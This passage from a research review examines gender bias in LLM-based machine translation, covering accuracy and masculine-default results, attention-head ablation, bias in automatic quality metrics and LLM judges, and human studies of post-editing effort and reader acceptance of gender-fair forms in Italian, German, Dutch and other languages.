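Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, applied both measures to five LLMs, using 1,582 pairs and four target languages. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B are general-purpose models. TowerInstruct is a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are versions of Gemma 2 adapted for translation. The table gives Minimal Pair Accuracy for each language and the range of masculine preference across all four.

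| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81.4–87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73.3–77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 83.7–87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69.1–78.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89.1–92.8% |

Translation training raised accuracy in every model and language. It also reduced stereotyping. Jobs dominated by women made up 72% to 87% of the pairs that the general models got right, but only 44% to 58% of those the translation models got right.

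The masculine preference weakened in TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 but was 3 to 7 percentage points stronger in TowerPlus than in Gemma 2. TowerPlus was the most accurate model and the best at using "she", but it was also the most likely to choose the masculine when the source had only "they".

GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both started from Gemma 2, so the difference between them must come from later training. One possible cause is a stage in which TowerPlus learned from pairs of better and worse translations. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these pairs came from corrections by professional linguists, and others were the best and worst of 24 candidates as scored by COMET. If COMET scores masculine forms higher, this stage could have strengthened the masculine default, but Manna and colleagues did not test that.

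The earlier comparison in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* separates two stages of training. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 on another 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in ten languages to produce TowerBase. A third of this text was parallel data from Europarl and other public corpora. They then trained TowerBase on instructions for translation and related tasks to produce TowerInstruct. The results below are for Italian.

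| Model | Correct pairs | Women translated correctly | Men translated correctly | Masculine without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 23.3% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 22.6% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

Training on nearly seven billion tokens of ordinary parallel data, mixed with twice as much single-language text, barely changed accuracy or the masculine default. Both improved only after instruction training. But TowerInstruct made more mistakes with men, so part of its gain for women came from using feminine forms more often in general.

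The instruction data included MT-GenEval, which has paired translations for women and men. Those pairs may have contributed to the improvement, but the study could not show which part of the data was responsible.

### Switching off attention heads

For each new piece of a translation, components of an LLM called attention heads gather information from the preceding text, including the English source. Each head gives every earlier piece a weight, and the weights add up to 1. One head in TowerInstruct gave "she" an average weight of 0.19 when the model was writing the Italian for the person the pronoun refers to, and 0.04 when it was writing the word for the other person in the sentence.

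The same head gave "she" a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in TowerBase, so most of the increase came with the parallel data, before the translations improved. TowerBase may have learned to locate the pronoun but not to use it when translating. Weights alone can't establish this, because a head can give a word a high weight and still have little effect on the output.

Manna and colleagues tested the effect by ablation, switching off parts of a network and measuring what changes. They ranked the attention heads of the three translation models by the weight each gave to the pronoun. They then set the output of the top heads to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20, and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as Italian "il" and "la". The article comes before the noun and nearly always determines its gender.

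They used only sentences from pairs that the model had translated correctly and in which it had preferred the right article. The table shows how often switching off the heads reversed that preference, with ranges for Italian, Spanish and French.

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4–6 of 1,024 | 74.3–79.1% | 4.3–9.5% |
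| GemmaX2 | 12–17 of 672 | 49.6–51.9% | 5.0–8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7–16 of 672 | 19.2–27.8% | 0.6–1.4% |

Switching off up to 20 randomly chosen heads barely changed the probabilities, so general damage to the network can't explain the result. Manna and colleagues conclude that these heads help correct a masculine default. The model needs the signal from "she" to write a feminine form, but it usually writes the masculine even when the signal from "he" is missing.

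Stereotypes affected the results too. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, 69.8% of the feminine forms became masculine for male-dominated jobs, compared with 31.3% for female-dominated jobs. When the pronoun's signal was weakened, the model apparently relied on the gender it associated with each job.

Although TowerPlus had the strongest masculine preference, it kept most of its feminine forms, so information about "she" must also reach its output by other routes. The ranking could miss heads that receive the information indirectly, and Manna and colleagues can't rule out that a separate, more widely spread mechanism handles "he".

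Speech translation shows a similar asymmetry. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports that removing the parts of a recording that had most influenced the choice of gender changed feminine forms to masculine far more often than the reverse, with only about 30% of masculine forms changing. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that "I" was usually the word that most influenced how a system marked the speaker's gender.

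The ablation results come from short template sentences, three related languages and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers left out German because articles such as "der" can be masculine or, in some grammatical cases, feminine. They measured only masculine and feminine articles in sentences that state a gender, so the experiment does not show which heads a model uses to produce neutral wording.

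Manna and colleagues suggest adjusting only the relevant heads instead of controlling the gender balance of huge training sets. They have not yet tried this.

### How a model uses a request for neutral wording

The mGeNTE tests left a puzzle about neutral wording, because LLMs often labelled a source correctly as neutral and then translated it with masculine forms. Savoldi and colleagues looked for an explanation in Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model in those tests. They used attribution, a method that estimates how strongly each piece of the input affects a chosen part of the output. The score for input piece i is:

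s(i) = |eᵢ · ∇ᵢL|

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the piece inside the model, and L is the sum of the model's raw scores for the chosen output. The gradient ∇ᵢL measures how much L would change if eᵢ changed slightly. The researchers then counted how often each part of the prompt was among the ten highest-scoring pieces.

The task definition contributed most to the label. The English source contributed little, though slightly more when it contained words such as "he" or "her". Savoldi and colleagues suspect that the model uses a shortcut, checking for gendered words and choosing "neutral" if it finds none.

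That shortcut works on mGeNTE, where ambiguous sources contain no such words by design. It would fail when the clue is in a neighbouring sentence that the model doesn't receive, or when a gendered word refers to someone else. A model trained on a corpus built like mGeNTE could learn the same shortcut.

The guidelines and the two sample neutral translations contributed most to the translation itself. The label "neutral" contributed about equally whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, which suggests that the model had not connected its label with the wording that should follow. The strong effect of just two samples supports the view that models need examples of neutral translation, although these samples were in the prompt, not the training data.

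A weakness of the method is that its formula takes the absolute value, so a piece that pushes the model towards a translation can score the same as one that pushes it away. The label might therefore have helped in one case and been outweighed in another. The scores also cover the whole translation, including many words unrelated to gender, and the analysis covers only one model.

### Neurons for gendered and neutral English

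A model might already have internal features for neutral language that developers could strengthen without new training data. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for such features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neurons here are the individual units in the part of each layer that processes information after the attention heads have gathered it.

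The researchers ran masculine, feminine and neutral English sentences through the models and selected neurons that were clearly more active for one category than for the other two. Most of these neurons were in the first few layers. The researchers then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms, with the neurons for the other two switched off.

When the target was masculine or feminine, the share of matching words rose in both models and on both datasets, but by less than one percentage point. When the target was neutral, the share rose in only one of four comparisons, by 0.22 points for Qwen, and stayed about the same or fell in the other three.

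Two people also judged samples of 200 rewrites, covering all three forms. They found the requested form in 85% and 87% of the ordinary rewrites, and in 99% and 94% of those made with neurons switched off. One judge thought the meaning was preserved in 93% of the ordinary rewrites but only 86% of the others.

You et al. acknowledge that their method may select neurons that aren't specific to gender, especially for neutral language. This is plausible because neutral English uses everyday words such as "person" and "they". The experiment didn't involve translation, and neutral Italian often requires restructuring the sentence, so neurons linked to English words may be of little use for producing it.

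### Following pronouns without losing the default

The results for TowerPlus fit the frequency account, in which training pushes a network towards the proportions in its data. Examples with "she" and "he" train it to handle sources that contain those pronouns, while its output for "they" depends on how translators handled ambiguous sources. A network can therefore learn to produce "la bibliotecaria" after "she" almost every time and still use the masculine when there is no gender cue.

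A corpus of paired masculine and feminine translations could therefore make a system more accurate for women without weakening its masculine default. To change the default, the corpus would also need source sentences where gender is ambiguous and the translation is not masculine. A corpus with only neutral translations risks weakening the default without improving accuracy for women.

Supporters of the data explanation can reply that these models were never trained on many gender-fair pairs. The published descriptions of the Tower models support this. Alves and colleagues list no gender-neutral corpus, and they excluded records from 2023 onwards from the instruction data, which rules out GeNTE's neutral translations. Rei and colleagues don't name one for TowerPlus either, although some of their data is proprietary. For GemmaX2, Manna and colleagues describe a similar training process but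 don't list the data.

The fact that these models still default to masculine forms is therefore weak evidence against gender-fair data. A stronger test would fine-tune models on gender-fair pairs and measure Minimal Pair Accuracy and the masculine default before and after. It would measure the default with a version of Prior Bias that also counts neutral translations.

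## Studies of the scores that filter data and rank systems

Developers can't read the millions of sentence pairs in a training corpus, so they use automatic scores to decide which pairs to keep, which outputs to reward in training, and which system translates better. If a score is lower for feminine or neutral translations than for equally good masculine ones, a filter that uses it can remove the gender-fair pairs that a team paid translators to write.

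Some scores, such as BLEU, compare a translation with a human reference. Quality estimation models score a translation using only the translation and its source, which makes them suitable for filtering a corpus, where each source usually has only one translation. Most are neural networks trained on human ratings. Examples are Google's MetricX and CometKiwi, which is related to COMET. Developers can also ask an LLM for a score from 0 to 100.

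### A neutral translation and a masculine reference

*An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives several Spanish translations of "Working as a teacher makes me happy". The table compares three of them with the masculine version, "Trabajar como profesor me hace contento". The last row is an invented mistranslation meaning "Working as a teacher makes me rich".

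| Translation | Matching words | Matching word pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine: Trabajar como profesora me hace contenta | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Neutral: Trabajar como docente me hace feliz | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Neutral: Trabajar como persona que enseña me procura mucha alegría | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0.20 |
| Wrong meaning: Trabajar como profesor me hace rico | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.82 |

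The score is a simplified BLEU, the square root of the product of the two fractions. For the version with "docente", this is √(4/6 × 2/5) = 0.52. Full BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words, which would reduce the first three scores to zero unless the program applies smoothing.

The mistranslation scores higher because it keeps "profesor". If the version with "docente" were the reference, it would score 1 and the masculine version would score 0.52. Several references would help, since BLEU counts a match with any of them, but no list can include every neutral wording.

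Few words in ordinary text refer to people, so gender has little effect on a system's overall BLEU score. A developer who chooses between systems by BLEU would hardly notice if one had learned to use neutral wording.

*FairTranslate* (2025), which tested four LLMs on English–French translation, reports that all four got their highest BLEU and COMET scores on masculine sentences and their lowest on inclusive ones. The models may have translated the inclusive sentences worse, so the gap may not be due to the metrics alone.

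### Masculine preference in quality estimation

In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) scored pairs of human translations that differ only in gendered words, to separate the effect of gender from that of quality. They used English sources that leave gender unspecified, including MT-GenEval sentences without the preceding sentence that reveals it. They divided the feminine version's score by the masculine version's, so a ratio of 1 means the two versions scored the same.

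Most of the 11 scores tested were significantly higher for the masculine version. This tendency was stronger in the larger CometKiwi models. On mGeNTE's ambiguous sources, all the scores except those from MetricX and one LLM, Mistral 7B, were significantly lower for neutral translations than for gendered ones. Some of that difference may be justified, because neutral versions often restructure the sentence and can shift its meaning.

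Two versions often differ in score by only a few percent, but the gap matters when a filter has a fixed threshold. Zaranis and colleagues found that with CometKiwi 23 XXL and a threshold of 0.8, 75% of the masculine Italian translations passed and only 63% of the feminine ones. They did not train a system on the filtered data or report pass rates for neutral translations. The BERTScore filter in the Italian rewriting experiment had a similar effect on neutral text, and an average professional rewrite would have failed its cutoff.

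Scores can also be wrong when the source states the gender. xCOMET XL, another neural model, scored the wrong gender form at least as high as the correct one in 10% of cases, and made 1.8 times as many errors for women as for men. When the gender clue was in the preceding sentence, which the researchers supplied along with its machine translation, the error rate rose to 24%, with seven times as many errors for women as for men.

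Some LLM scores seemed fair because they hardly changed with gender. Mistral 7B had an average feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.996 for ambiguous sources. But when the preceding sentence stated the gender, it gave the right and wrong forms the same score 85% of the time. GPT-4o did so 38% of the time.

The researchers also used two CometKiwi models to choose the best of 50 candidate translations from TowerInstruct. Without this step, masculine matches with the references exceeded feminine ones by 45.7 points. The gap rose to 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and fell to 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Most of the imbalance therefore came from the translation model rather than the CometKiwi scores.

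Training on scored translations could have a larger effect because it changes the model itself. The results for related scores make COMET a more plausible cause of TowerPlus's strong masculine default, but testing this would require training the same model with a less biased score.

### The WMT 2025 challenge set

Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, ran a larger test for the WMT 2025 competition. They started from GAMBIT, a collection of English texts about people in many occupations, none of which states the person's gender. They added Turkish and Finnish versions of these texts, and masculine and feminine translations into 11 languages, which gave 33 language pairs with 8,771 texts each. In one example, the Italian translations begin with "Il Professore" and "La Professoressa" and are otherwise identical.

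Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the translations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked a tenth of them for differences other than gender. The share that passed ranged from 86.8% for Icelandic to 98.4% for Portuguese. The researchers reviewed about 100 of the rejected pairs and found that most were fine. Some translations are still unnatural, such as the Icelandic version of the professor example, which adds the titles "Herra" (Mr) and "Frú" (Mrs).

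All ten scores in the analysis showed statistically significant differences between the two versions in every language. With so many texts, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the size of the difference matters more. For CometKiwi 22, the average difference was 0.010, and its published scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.87.

Filandrianos and colleagues also express each difference as a percentage of the score's observed range. These percentages run from 3.1% to 104.3%, but an average difference can't exceed the range of the individual scores. The published ranges must be too narrow, so the percentages don't reliably show how large the differences are. The 104.3% is for UvA-MT, which the organisers ran only on English sources. Including this system only for English could by itself explain why the average differences were larger for English than for Finnish and Turkish.

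The direction of the differences doesn't depend on those ranges. The strongest masculine preferences were for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and the strongest feminine ones were for jobs such as fashion model and midwife. Of the ten occupations with the strongest feminine preference on average, CometKiwi 22 still favoured the masculine for four, and another score, Polycand-1, did so for nine. The scores therefore combine occupational stereotypes with a general masculine preference, as translation systems do.

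The difference also tended to be larger in texts with more gendered words. If each gendered word adds to the penalty, the penalty would be largest in languages that mark gender on many words, such as Italian. The challenge set has no neutral translations, so it can't show how the newer scores rate them.

### FairQE

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to correct the bias without retraining the scoring model. Their method has four steps:

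- An LLM finds words in the source and translation that refer to people, and decides whether the source states their gender.
- It writes masculine, feminine or neutral variants of the translation.
- An ordinary quality estimation model scores the original and the variants, and the LLM gives the original its own score after comparing it with them.
- A formula combines the two scores for the original and gives the LLM more weight when the ordinary model seems more biased.

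For an ambiguous source, the bias b is the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary scores. For a gendered source, b measures how far a form with the wrong gender outscores the right one. If only one kind of bias is present, the LLM's weight is:

w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

If the ordinary scores range from 0.80 to 0.85, b is 0.05 and the LLM's score counts for 20% of the result. If all variants have the same ordinary score, the LLM's score has no effect on the result.

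The table shows the results with CometKiwi 22 as the ordinary model and GPT-4.1 mini as the LLM.

| Measure | CometKiwi 22 | FairQE |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine score divided by masculine, six languages | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Neutral score divided by gendered, German | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| Neutral score divided by gendered, Spanish | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Neutral score divided by gendered, Italian | 0.969 | 0.973 |
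| Right form preferred, source states gender, Arabic | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Right form preferred, source states gender, German | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Right form preferred, source states gender, Hindi | 55.3% | 74.0% |

FairQE removed more than half of the gap between feminine and masculine translations but much less of the penalty for neutral ones. It did better on neutral wording with MetricX as the ordinary model, but neutral translations still scored lower than gendered ones, with ratios of 0.988 to 0.995. The LLM's score alone, with a feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.983, was no fairer than CometKiwi 22's, so the improvement came from combining the two scores.

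The correction also made the score more accurate in general on English–German translations, where its average correlation with human quality ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.812. But the method needs several LLM calls for each sentence that mentions people, so using it to filter a corpus of millions of pairs would be expensive.

### Measuring neutrality

A quality score doesn't show whether a translation is neutral, so researchers need a separate measure. One method checks the output for gendered words that annotators marked in a reference translation, but a system may choose other words. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this mismatch left at least 20% of the samples in each test without a result.

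Another method uses a classifier trained for a single language, so each additional language requires new training data. The classifier's input doesn't include the source text, so its output can't show whether the source justifies a gendered word.

Piergentili and colleagues instead tested LLMs as judges, giving them instructions and examples and having them label translations. The LLMs did best when they first listed every phrase about a person and marked its gender. In one Spanish translation, for example, GPT-4o marked "los ciudadanos" (the citizens) and "se sientan estafados" (feel swindled) as masculine, then labelled the whole sentence as gendered.

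On human-written translations, GPT-4o was right in 90.7% of cases for Italian and up to 95.1% for German. The existing Italian classifier was right in 81.4% of cases on the same Italian translations. On Italian translations written by GPT-4, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate than the classifier. All the models were generally less accurate when they also had to decide whether the source justified the gender.

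The labels also limit what such a judge can detect. A translation with one gendered phrase gets the same label as one with five. When the judge reads the source, its instructions treat a neutral translation as acceptable even if the source states a gender. A system that turned "Patientinnen" into a neutral word in a passage about women would not be penalized. Projects also define errors differently. *ConGA*, for example, does not treat a gendered translation of an ambiguous source as an error in itself.

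### Errors in automatic gender labels

In a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove tested whether programs can identify the gender of individual Italian nouns. In each of 1,000 machine translations of WinoMT sentences, a linguist labelled the noun for one person as masculine, feminine or unknown. "Unknown" covered forms such as "l'assistente" (the assistant), where neither the article nor the noun shows gender.

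WinoMT's program, which matches English words to Italian ones and then looks up the grammatical gender of the Italian words, agreed with the linguist in 88% to 92% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM, agreed in 90% to 92%. For the "unknown" nouns, however, the program's F1 score was 0.63 to 0.67 and the LLM's was 0.40 to 0.57. The LLM usually assigned a gender to these nouns, and in one case its explanation for "feminine" was that "assistente" ends in "-e". WinoMT's accuracy score counts "unknown" as an error, so a system loses points for using a noun that can refer to a person of any gender.

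Di Natale and colleagues checked labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, against human labels for all 544 German translations in their study. Both models were wrong in 12.0% of cases. They mislabelled only 3% to 4% of the non-binary translations but 26% to 30% of those with a single gender. Many of the disputed words were compounds such as "Bürgerservice", which other annotators might not count as masculine.

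The table shows how often LLM judges disagreed with human labels. The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Judge | Material | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Human-written Italian | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | Human-written German | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | Machine translations from the mGeNTE tests, four languages | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | The same machine translations | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | German machine translations, four categories | 12.0% |
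| Qwen3-8B | One noun in Italian machine translations | 8–10% |

The mGeNTE figures for machine translations come from 1,000 outputs that people labelled for Savoldi and colleagues. On these outputs, GPT-4o's error was 4% for Spanish, 8% for Italian and 11% for both German and Greek. German had the lowest error on human-written text, so tests on such text can make a judge seem more reliable than it is on machine translations. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer errors.

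Errors that affect both labels equally make systems look more alike. If a judge mislabels a share e of both neutral and gendered sentences, and the true neutral share is t, the measured share is:

m = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

With an error rate of 8% in both directions, true shares of 20% and 80% would be measured as about 25% and 75%. Errors that fall mostly in one direction can distort the measured share more. If a judge passes 28% of gendered translations as neutral and rejects 3% of neutral ones, roughly the pattern in the German study, a system that is neutral 20% of the time would appear neutral 42% of the time.

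LLM judges are even less reliable for finer ratings. Wróblewska and Żuk had an LLM and a person rate the inclusivity of Polish translations, and their ratings correlated at only 0.52.

### Which findings depend on LLM judges

The evidence for the masculine default depends little on these judges. People classified the German translations in *Building Bridges*, Lardelli's Italian translations, and the Glitter translations made without special instructions. Di Natale and colleagues also used human labels to compare the two DeepSeek models. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) did use an LLM judge, for translations into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, and also found a masculine default, with exceptions mainly in Dutch.

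The figures for how often models produce neutral wording are less certain, because they come from LLM judges in both the mGeNTE translation tests and the experiments with Italian rewriters. An error rate of 8% for every model could not create the 25-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B in the rewriting experiment. But the judge was GPT-4o, from the same developer as GPT-4.1, and it might be more likely to score wording like its own as neutral. Di Natale and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing judges from a different developer than the translation models. People could label a sample of each Italian rewriter's output to check whether GPT-4o's errors favoured GPT-4.1.

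## Studies of translators, readers and users

Automatic scores can't show how much work a wrong gender causes, or which gender-fair forms people want. Researchers have seldom asked the people concerned. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that included human assessment. In 18 of those, the people involved, often expert linguists, took part as judges of a system's output rather than as users.

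### The extra work of feminine translations

Savoldi and colleagues asked 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 high-school students) to correct translations from Google Translate. Each test had 250 English sentences. Participants edited every translation into two versions, one for a woman and one for a man, but nobody edited the same sentence twice. They made only essential corrections.

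The sentences came from MT-GenEval, which draws on Wikipedia, and MuST-SHE, which is based on TED talks. Some state the person's gender, but others, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor", don't. The table shows the number of edits per 100 words and the total editing time in hours and minutes.

| Sentences and editors | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine | Time, feminine | Time, masculine |
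|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender stated, professionals | 8.2 | 5.2 | 2:58 | 2:11 |
| Italian, TED talks, gender not stated, professionals | 8.1 | 3.2 | 2:33 | 1:27 |
| Italian, Wikipedia, gender not stated, professionals | 16.5 | 5.5 | 2:38 | 0:57 |
| Spanish, Wikipedia, gender not stated, professionals | 14.9 | 5.8 | 2:13 | 1:13 |
| German, Wikipedia, gender not stated, professionals | 15.6 | 2.5 | 2:12 | 0:30 |
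| Italian, Wikipedia, gender not stated, students | 13.2 | 1.8 | 2:08 | 0:29 |

(The paper prints 5.47 for German masculine edits, but its own average and percentage difference both require 2.54.)

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long as the masculine ones. The paper also describes them as needing four times as many edits, but its averages of 12.74 and 3.98 give a ratio of 3.2. Participants changed 221 of 250 sentences for the feminine versions and 64 for the masculine ones. Unchanged sentences counted as zero time, although someone had to read them, so the time ratio probably overstates the difference in total work.

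The students' results isolate gender most clearly, since they corrected little else. The professionals also made general improvements, which added edits to both versions.

Savoldi and colleagues priced the professionals' Italian edits under a common scheme in which the price per word rises once a translation needs more than 10 edits per 100 words. The feminine versions would cost a customer €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. The difference depends on the threshold, because the feminine average, 10.92, was only just above it. Under a flat price per word, the customer would pay the same for both and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

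The usual automatic measure of gender bias, the gap between a sentence's feminine and masculine BLEU scores, correlated only weakly with the gap in editing effort (−0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time). A developer could therefore reduce a system's measured bias without saving its users much work.

Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, so the difference would be smaller in texts that mention few people. The researchers told participants which gender to use, so the results show the effort needed to produce a translation with a specified gender. The results also support adding feminine examples to training data, but the researchers excluded neutral wording because participants' familiarity with it varies.

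### Post-editing into gender-fair German

In *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, Lardelli and Gromann (2023) asked six professional translators to each correct three English–German translations by DeepL, using gender-neutral wording for one text, gender-inclusive characters for another and a system of new endings and pronouns for the third. The texts, about 150 words each, described non-binary actors joining television series. DeepL had made errors in 26 of the 31 phrases that involved gender.

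The translators took 20 minutes on average with neutral wording, 18 with inclusive characters and 24 with the new systems. These differences were not statistically significant, and times varied more between translators than between strategies. One translator needed about ten minutes for every text, while another needed 22 to 35. All six worked on the texts in the same order and used each strategy on a different text, so tiredness or the text itself could explain some of the extra time with the new systems.

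Each strategy caused difficulties. Five translators struggled to find a neutral word for a secondary-school "student". Inclusive characters were easier, but "doctor" caused problems because "Arzt" and "Ärztin" differ in their first letter as well as their ending. When translators used one of the new systems, they made at least one mistake in applying it in 35% of the phrases. One translator replaced the article in "die Kinder" (the children) with a new one, although the phrase is already neutral.

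Five of the six said they would prefer to mix neutral wording and inclusive characters. Translators may therefore write this mixed German if left to choose, but a corpus that assigns one strategy to each text would contain less of it.

The five translators who chose the gender star still combined it with articles in four different ways, including "der\*die Schauspieler\*in", "der/die Schauspieler\*in" and "die\*r Schauspieler\*in" (the actor). A project that uses several translators to produce gender-star reference translations would need a style guide that covers articles as well as nouns.

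In a later study by Lardelli, *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), twelve language professionals either post-edited three texts about non-binary actors or translated them from scratch. Post-editing was usually faster, but the participants still found it demanding. Lardelli's book *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025) reports that the new systems increased screen activity and perceived effort, and that people used them less successfully. Participants again preferred a combination of neutral and inclusive forms.

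Post-editing, as in Glitter, is therefore a reasonable but slow way to make a corpus. At the 7.9 seconds per word that Lardelli and Gromann measured for neutral wording, a translator would finish about 18 25-word sentences in an hour. Producing all three versions of 1,500 such sentences would take about 250 hours. The texts in the study had many references to people, so ordinary text should go faster.

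### A non-binary character in Dutch subtitles

In a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem studied how Dutch speakers react to translations of "they" when it refers to Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education*.

Dutch has no standard pronoun for a non-binary person. Two common choices are "die", which usually means "that one" or "who", and "hen", which usually means "them". Netflix's human translators used both as subjects. ModernMT, a commercial translation system, translated 26 of 36 references to the non-binary character Cal with the plural pronoun "ze" or "zij", which makes Cal sound like several people.

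In May 2025, the researchers showed participants a scene of about 90 seconds with one of three sets of subtitles, which differed only in these pronouns. They also asked which pronouns participants found acceptable in general. Of 124 responses, 77 were usable.

In the general ratings, "die" and "hen" scored significantly higher than "zij" but did not differ significantly from each other. Participants aged 36 and over gave lower ratings overall and rated "hen" slightly above the other two. People who knew of non-binary people, or who had a positive attitude to gender-fair language, rejected "zij" more strongly. Attitudes predicted the ratings better than age or gender did, although younger participants tended to have more positive attitudes.

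The reactions to the subtitles themselves were less clear. The table gives average quality ratings out of 5.

| Subject pronoun | Viewers analysed | Subtitles as a whole | References to Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| die | 13 | 4.54 | 4.44 |
| hen | 23 | 3.65 | 3.82 |
| ze (plural) | 10 | 3.90 | 3.60 |

Tests of the overall ratings found no significant differences between the versions. The groups were small because the researchers kept only the 46 viewers who could recall the pronouns in both languages. Among viewers who remembered the English pronoun, 23 of 24 also remembered "hen", but only 13 of 19 remembered "die" and 10 of 17 remembered "ze". Excluding people who didn't notice a pronoun probably removed some of the viewers it disturbed least.

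The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and most were young. More than a third identified as queer, so their preferences can't represent those of Dutch speakers in general.

The right translation also depends on whom the pronoun refers to. Daems and colleagues cite earlier research in which Dutch readers accepted a plural for people in general. The same plural is a poor translation when the pronoun refers to one person, Cal.

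### When neutral wording hides a person

A translator can often avoid the pronoun. Daems and colleagues found that in seven of the 36 references to Cal, the Dutch subtitles either avoided it or used the reflexive "zichzelf" (themself), which fits any gender. They cite the translation scholar Ártemis López, who distinguishes such indirect wording from direct non-binary language, which makes the identity visible. Indirect wording may be less controversial with a general audience, but it can erase the character's identity.

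A German post-edit reported by Lardelli and Gromann shows how easily a translation can avoid misgendering someone but still change the meaning. The English text says that a loose uniform makes Cal "feel more comfortable in who they are", but the translator wrote "weil sich diese angenehmer anfühlt" (because it feels more comfortable). A test that checks only for gendered words would accept this translation, even though it turns a remark about identity into one about clothing.

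Published translations differ widely in how visible they make non-binary characters. Lardelli and Gromann describe research on *One Day at a Time*, another Netflix series. Of its four Spanish versions, only the dubbing for Spain used the new pronoun "elle" for a non-binary character. The others used feminine forms, a literal plural or both. The French subtitles used "on" (one, we). Polish translations of three other series left out the characters' non-binary identity completely.

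Neutral wording for pensioners in a parliamentary speech, by contrast, omits nothing about identity, because the speaker isn't describing anyone's identity. The right translation of a sentence therefore depends on why the source leaves out "he" and "she".

### Familiarity, clients and official rules

Opponents of the gender star often argue that it makes German harder to read. In *The Readability of the Non-Binary Gender Star in German*, Zacharski, Kruppa and Ferstl tested this with 97 students aged 18 to 29 and 80 non-students aged 30 to 80. Participants decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word.

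Fewer than 3% of all participants rejected nouns with a star as German words, according to the study's summary in the collection *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution*. Among the rest, students accepted these nouns as quickly and as often as masculine and feminine ones. Non-students were slower and accepted them less often, but they soon became faster during the experiment. This suggests that practice matters more than the star itself. The task used single words, so it can't show how people cope with a page of starred articles and pronouns, the main worry of Lardelli and Gromann's translators.

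Training may also make gender-fair language easier to produce. Sofie Decock, a linguist at Ghent University, reported in a keynote at the 2026 workshop that interpreters became more fluent and accurate after targeted practice in non-binary language. If familiarity has such effects, a survey taken today may not reliably predict what readers will accept after a few years of use.

Clients and employers limit translators' use of gender-fair language, whatever readers prefer. Two of Lardelli and Gromann's six translators left the decision to the client or based it on the assignment. A patent translator didn't use gender-fair language at all because clients in that field don't want it.

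Governments also disagree about gender-inclusive writing. In a circular of November 2017, the French prime minister asked ministers not to use it in official texts and described the masculine as a neutral form for both sexes. The circular also required feminine job titles for individual women. In 2019, the German city of Hanover told its staff to use neutral wording where possible and the gender star elsewhere, but in 2024 Bavaria barred its state authorities from using the star, colon or similar characters inside words.

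A system that always writes the gender star would break the rules in a Bavarian ministry, while neutral wording would be acceptable in both places. A corpus of neutral wording is therefore more widely usable for administrative German, but it could be the worse choice for an article about a non-binary actor.

### One target or several

An ordinary parallel corpus has one translation for each source sentence, so its builder has to settle these disagreements in advance. If the builder picks the gender star, the system learns it as the normal form for every reader and purpose. If each translator chooses freely, the corpus reflects real usage better, but the system may split its probability among the variants and default to the masculine.

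Supporters of better data can answer that a corpus can include several translations of each source passage, as the Glitter corpus of Pranav and colleagues does. If each translation were tagged, for example as "neutral" or "star", a Bavarian office could request the neutral style. A tag could also mark passages about a non-binary person, so that the system learns to use that person's pronoun.

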